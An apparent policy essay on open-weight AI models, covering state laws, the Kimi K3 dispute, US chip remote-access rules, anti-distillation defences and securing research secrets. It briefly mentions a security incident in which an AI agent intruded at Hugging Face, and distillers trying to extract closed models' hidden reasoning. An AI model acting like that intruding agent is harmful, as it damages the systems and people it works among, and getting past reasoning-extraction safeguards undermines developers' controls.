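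California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open weights. Under the law, deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, such as by posting its weights online. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. To reach the compute threshold, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4. Training Ai2's Olmo 3 took about a hundredth of the threshold compute.

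New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and are also aimed at large frontier developers. The state laws would therefore apply to a big American company that published the weights of a true frontier model, but not to most current open-weight developers. They mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, with independent audits in Illinois from 2028, so a company that complies can still publish its weights.

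Federal policy has favoured openness since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which left the decision on releasing a model to its developer and called for a "supportive environment" for open models. The federal government also has a voluntary framework, dated 31 July 2026, for reviewing models before release. It has withheld the text in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, so outsiders cannot tell how the framework treats open weights.

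More recent proposals concern Chinese models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, the administration was considering making American companies disclose which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Disclosure might deter some customers, but neither measure would stop Moonshot or Zhipu from publishing a model.

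### The dispute over Kimi K3

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, reports suggested that some American officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed an open letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and the list had reached 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

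Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first argues that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies use advanced models without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

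字母榜 describes a case in which open weights helped defenders. While Hugging Face was investigating a security incident involving an AI agent, safety restrictions on some closed tools blocked its requests for help. Its staff instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines, analysed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and contained the intrusion. The incident shows that safeguards on closed models can get in the way of legitimate security work, but one case cannot establish whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

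Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, a danger that does not depend on whether the weights are public. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not help there either, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

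Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but did not agree that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defences would take years.

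His example shows a problem with any rule on release. A delay of four to eight months is long enough for many rounds of software updates, but it is only a fraction of the time he thinks biological defences would take. To prevent biological misuse, every capable developer would have to withhold the dangerous ability for years, and a national rule cannot achieve that. Amodei accepts this, and wrote that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because China would benefit too.

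The letter passes the same test in most cases. An American ban on publishing weights would not have kept K3 off the internet, and the best American open models trail the best Chinese ones. The exception is an American model well ahead of every open-weight rival, because releasing it would give attackers a new ability months early. A national rule could reasonably restrict the release of such a model without restricting weaker ones.

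To apply such a rule, regulators would need to measure how much harm the model could do and how much more it can do than the best model already available for download. The first measurement fits the recommendation by CNAS (2026) to judge Chinese systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". A dangerous model that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little to justify a national ban, though it may justify stronger defences.

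In arguing against a ban on use, Amodei overlooks the American companies that host Chinese models for others. Together AI, Fireworks AI and several others offered K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so some attackers will rent access. An American rule could require these hosts to check their customers and watch for misuse, though attackers could still use a host abroad or run a smaller model themselves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

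Both sides were also defending their businesses. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft sells cloud computing, so both gain when more people run cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with those cheap models.

### What the House committees recommended

The 12 recommendations in the House committees' November 2026 report mostly concern the use of Chinese models and the lack of American alternatives. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months.

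The committees want to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow waivers, from federal systems and contract work. They also want a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product, and regular government testing of Chinese models. The chairmen's foreword compares the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

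These procurement rules would bind American agencies and companies, so they could reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden faults, but they would not delay attackers. They would not have affected the attacker in the committees' own example, a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, that attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

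The committees also propose an American open-weight initiative, and their chairmen asked the administration to give developers access to federal computing resources. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) also calls for making safer American open models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights.

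This is the committees' one major proposal that acts directly on developers the United States can reach. If the new models are no stronger than Chinese ones already available, they would give attackers little new. But building them would give more American engineers practice at training large models, and the public investment the open letter requests in shared data sets, tools and evaluations would spread know-how further. If American open models overtook the Chinese ones, each release would have to meet the same test as any other model that gives attackers a new ability.

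### China's choice

China's government has the most direct power over the best open-weight models, and it has not settled its policy. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping told his audience to "encourage open source and openness" but also to "ensure security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) takes the two remarks together as a sign of unresolved tension. He infers that officials considered the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because Beijing could have stopped the releases.

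Openness helps China by spreading its technology abroad, attracting investment to start-ups and undercutting expensive American models. It also eases China's chip shortage, because other companies can run the models on their own hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) that publishing the weights lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity". American chip controls may therefore make Chinese companies more willing to publish weights.

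Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change Beijing's mind, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. He wrote in August, before outside testers published their findings on GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Evaluators can catch an obvious problem in two weeks, but defenders have little time to repair their software.

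The evidence since then is mixed. The House committees' chairmen wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But 字母榜, citing only accounts in circulation, reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors the company would probably keep publishing its strongest models.

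A Chinese ban on releases would slow the spread of new abilities more than an American one, because it would apply to the developers of the best open models. But Ergo arrived only four weeks after K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the delay in general ability could be short. The House committees' plan to support American open-weight developers would shorten it further, because their models would replace the ones China withheld.

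If both governments adopted the same rule, it would cover nearly every company that can now train such a model, though perhaps not for long. If training efficiency improves at the rate Aschenbrenner gives, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3 could then train it in 17 days instead of 166, and companies outside both countries already have clusters of that size.

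## What this means for controls on chips, model outputs and research secrets

Besides restricting the release of existing models' weights, a government can make it harder for followers to build frontier models by limiting their access to chips, rival models' outputs and research secrets. Each approach rests on a different assumption about what followers lack. Chip controls make sense if followers already know how to train a frontier model, because a team without that skill would get little from the chips. Restricting access to model outputs matters most if followers struggle to make good training material themselves. Protecting research secrets is worthwhile only if followers have the skill to use a stolen method but would need a long time to discover it themselves.

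### The rule on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but a Chinese company could still use chips in someone else's data centre.

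A new rule, in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and that it would stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on physical shipments. The rule controls the supply of chips to the data centre, not the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who sends advanced American chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of these companies count too.

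A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

H100: 1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

Limit: 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If 750 H100s ran at the speed DeepSeek got from its similar H800s, a company could stay within the limit and repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's flagship of late 2024, in about 148 days. Repeating the pretraining of DeepSeek-V4, its flagship of 2026, would take about 440 days.

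To close some obvious loopholes, the rule treats linked data centres as one and also applies if an owner later switches chips to Chinese customers. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the chips might end up elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement for these five countries if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

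A Chinese developer might still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run many small experiments, which is how teams learn what works. The rule therefore limits large training runs more than small-scale research.

The US has also loosened some controls. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for direct sales of some chips to China. The November rule itself repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have controlled exports of some model weights but that the government never enforced.

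On 12 January 2026, the House passed a bill that would broaden BIS's power by letting it regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version, and predicts that cloud companies would have to check foreign customers more thoroughly.

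Suppliers reacted to the November rule within days. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Such a halt also affects local businesses that have no Chinese customers. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand.

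Chip controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of American controls from 2022 to 2024, says that officials underestimated how far companies could get with large numbers of weaker chips. It also says they relied too much on limiting the speed of connections between chips, a limit manufacturers could evade by selling chips with adjustable speeds. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor much more advanced than the controls were meant to let China produce. According to Constantin, Zhipu (Z.ai) has now partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

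### Moonshot's estimate

Moonshot depends heavily on chips it rents abroad. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times reports that, according to people familiar with the company who spoke to Reuters, Moonshot expects this six-month interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. 陳 adds that computing power inside China could not make up the shortfall.

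This estimate is some of the most direct evidence on whether chips or skill limits an open-weight developer. Moonshot would keep the same researchers and knowledge after losing the chips, so the loss should make little difference if a lack of skill set its pace. But losing chips would slow any team, even one that also lacked important methods. The estimate suggests that Moonshot could develop models faster with more chips, but not that chips are all that separates it from Anthropic.

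It also doesn't show how much of the present six months depends on chips. Let a be the months of work that would take as long with any number of chips, b the months of work that now depend on them, and s the share of its chips that Moonshot keeps. The new interval is

I = a + b / s

where a + b = 6. If all six months depend on chips, the interval doubles when Moonshot loses half of them. If only two months do, it doubles when Moonshot loses three-quarters, since 4 + 2 / 0.25 = 12. Outsiders would have to know what share of Moonshot's chips is abroad to tell these cases apart.

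More time between models would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last. The average lag over a release cycle is the lag on release day plus half the time until the next model. Kimi K3 was about three months behind when its weights came out, so its average lag would be about six months if the next model came six months later, and about nine months if it came a year later.

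The estimate comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. Constantin reports that Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also applies to European data centres, but only above the limit, and BIS can grant licences. Comparing Moonshot with Zhipu, which has its own data centre, would help show whether overseas chips are the main constraint. If they are, Moonshot's releases should slow more than Zhipu's, although one of Reuters' sources said the rule could also delay Zhipu's overdue GLM-5.5.

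### Making closed models harder to copy

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to find and block the accounts that distillers use. Distillers building a training set tend to send huge numbers of similar requests, often spread over many accounts, so the companies look for traffic that ordinary customers would not produce. The companies also hide much of their models' reasoning and show users a summary, which makes the answers less useful to distillers. Distillers try to get past this protection; according to Constantin, OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

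These defences are useful only if equivalent training data is slow or expensive for followers to make. Anthropic's early results suggest that its defences work, but a distiller can move to another company's models, as Moonshot reportedly did. A government could ask every American developer to adopt similar safeguards, but that would not cover Chinese open-weight models.

Blocking accounts also catches honest users. Suppose that a company has 10 million accounts and that 24,000 belong to distillers, the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported in February. A detector that catches 99 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would block:

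Distillers: 0.99 × 24,000 ≈ 23,800

Honest users: 0.001 × 9,976,000 ≈ 10,000

Three in ten of the blocked accounts would belong to honest users. Researchers are especially likely to be blocked, because testing a model for bias or dangerous behaviour can mean sending it thousands of nearly identical questions. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model reached an answer legitimately.

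Banning distillation would be even harder to justify. Fedasiuk argues that nobody could enforce a ban, since any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He adds that if American companies made their models impossible to distil, two or three frontier labs would benefit and every other developer would lose out. Open research would also suffer. Ai2, for example, trained Olmo 3 partly on reasoning generated by other developers' models.

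Fedasiuk thinks the government already has the legal powers to punish the fraud instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". Sanctions would spare honest customers, but officials would first have to establish who was behind a network of false accounts. Sanctions would also have little effect on a developer that does not need American customers, suppliers or investors.

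### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most detailed study of how to protect research secrets in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. They sort these insights by when developers use them:

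- In pretraining, they include model designs, scaling laws and ways of cleaning data.
- In post-training, they include methods of reinforcement learning and cheap ways to fine-tune a model.
- When a model is in use, they include ways to make it answer faster, or better, without retraining it.

The definition covers both methods that fit in a document and knowledge that experts have not written down. It excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

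A large model's weights are easier to protect than research secrets because of their size. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. If a lab limited outgoing traffic from its servers to a million bytes a second, a thief would need 32 days to copy them, and the lab would have time to notice. By contrast, someone could pass on ByteDance's higher limit for GRPO in one sentence.

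Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no clear link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. One of the most valuable, the attention mechanism in the Transformer, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Methods are also held in many places, including code, slides, chat messages and people's memories. Some are visible in the product. For example, anyone who used o1 could see that OpenAI had found a way to make a model reason at length. The study lists 44 ways an insight could leak. Its 20 expert participants rated risks involving people, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible for attackers of every level of ability. These ratings are judgements rather than counts of actual leaks.

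A stolen method can also be more useful than a stolen model. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. To use the method, the thief still needs chips, data and capable engineers, or a buyer who has them. DeepSeek shows that good methods can partly replace chips. The study uses it to illustrate how stolen insights could make up for a shortage of chips, but it is a poor example of theft because DeepSeek published many of its best-known methods itself.

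RAND proposes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build them around compartmentalisation, which means that each person and computer system has access to only part of what the lab knows:

| Level | Main measures | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary good security, with access for those who need it | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of secrets, separated networks, checks on suppliers, programmes to detect disloyal staff | Larger, but manageable for a normal company |
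| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, limits on remote work, travel and communication | Large, with years of preparation and possibly government help |

Many frontier labs may already meet the lower security levels. A lab would need the upper levels to stop a capable foreign intelligence service, the threat that most worries Washington. Those levels would probably slow its research, because compartmentalisation makes it harder for staff to share tacit knowledge, and people who understand several steps of training are valuable partly for what they can tell one another.

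The study does not identify which insights a lab should protect. Secrecy is most useful for methods that rivals would take years to find. OpenAI's method for training o1 stayed secret for only months, which would hardly be long enough to justify moving the researchers into a shielded building.

### Publishing later

A lab can publish a method after a delay instead of releasing it at once or keeping it secret for good. Ben Cottier's estimates from the GPT-3 period support waiting. He thought EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model about two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code first, and that Meta would have saved about two weeks on OPT. But he was 90 per cent confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they already had their own code. Late publication would still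 help universities and independent researchers.

The case for waiting is stronger now that followers catch up faster. If a lab publishes a method after d months and rivals would take k months to find it themselves, they have it after

min(d, k)

months. Any delay longer than k therefore costs the lab nothing. The earlier example of an open model that trailed Fable 5 by four months put the knowledge lag at up to seven and a half months. If that is typical, a lab that published its methods after a year would give most serious rivals little they didn't have. The exceptions are methods that nobody else has found and methods that mainly help someone build a weapon, and a lab could hold those back for longer.

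Permanent secrecy has drawbacks that a short delay avoids. RAND's example of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers guide a model's training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that anyone who had obtained it early could have made all their later models more useful. The method also made models better at following their developers' intentions. If its inventors had kept it secret in 2017, other labs would have lacked a safety technique as well as a commercial advantage, and outside researchers could not have looked for its faults.

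Secrecy also makes it harder to assess the labs. Because Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research, outsiders know less about how fast the frontier is moving. Labs also have their own reason to publish. Cottier suggested that they described GPT-3-like models in such detail partly because good researchers want others to see and check their work.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

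People who favour international controls on AI often cite nuclear controls as an example. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that nuclear controls depend on scarce materials, because every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but companies have smuggled them to China in large numbers, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. The article concludes that export controls are only a delaying measure.

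Moonshot's estimate fits that conclusion but also suggests that the delay could be substantial. A chip shortage that doubles the time between a leading developer's models is a real obstacle, though a much weaker one than a lack of plutonium. Tacit knowledge is a second barrier to building nuclear weapons, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, but it seems to be a lower barrier for language models.

The comparison no longer holds once a model exists. Soviet scientists had the spy Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb, but they still had to produce the plutonium and learn to make every part. Someone who obtains a model's weights and has the hardware to run them can use the model without any of the skill that went into training it. The 2.8 terabytes in the earlier example would fit on a disk costing a few hundred dollars, and each copy works as well as the original.

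The world could not "uninvent" a published model by letting its makers' skills decay, because a stored copy of Kimi K3 would keep working as long as people had computers to run it. Theft of a closed lab's weights is also a more urgent threat than theft of a bomb design, because the thief can use the weights the same day without their makers' skills.

Nuclear weapons and AI systems also age differently. According to AI Frontiers, even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an AI system's value depends on how well it performs. An old model is therefore less useful against defenders who have newer ones. This helps defenders in cybersecurity, but less so in biology, where, as Amodei warned, defences take far longer to build.

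Controls on chips, model outputs and research secrets can delay only models that developers have not yet built or published. The people who downloaded K3.1 Pro in November will still have their copies, whatever the controls. If they delay K4 from January to the middle of 2027, defenders will have about six more months to prepare for whatever it can do.
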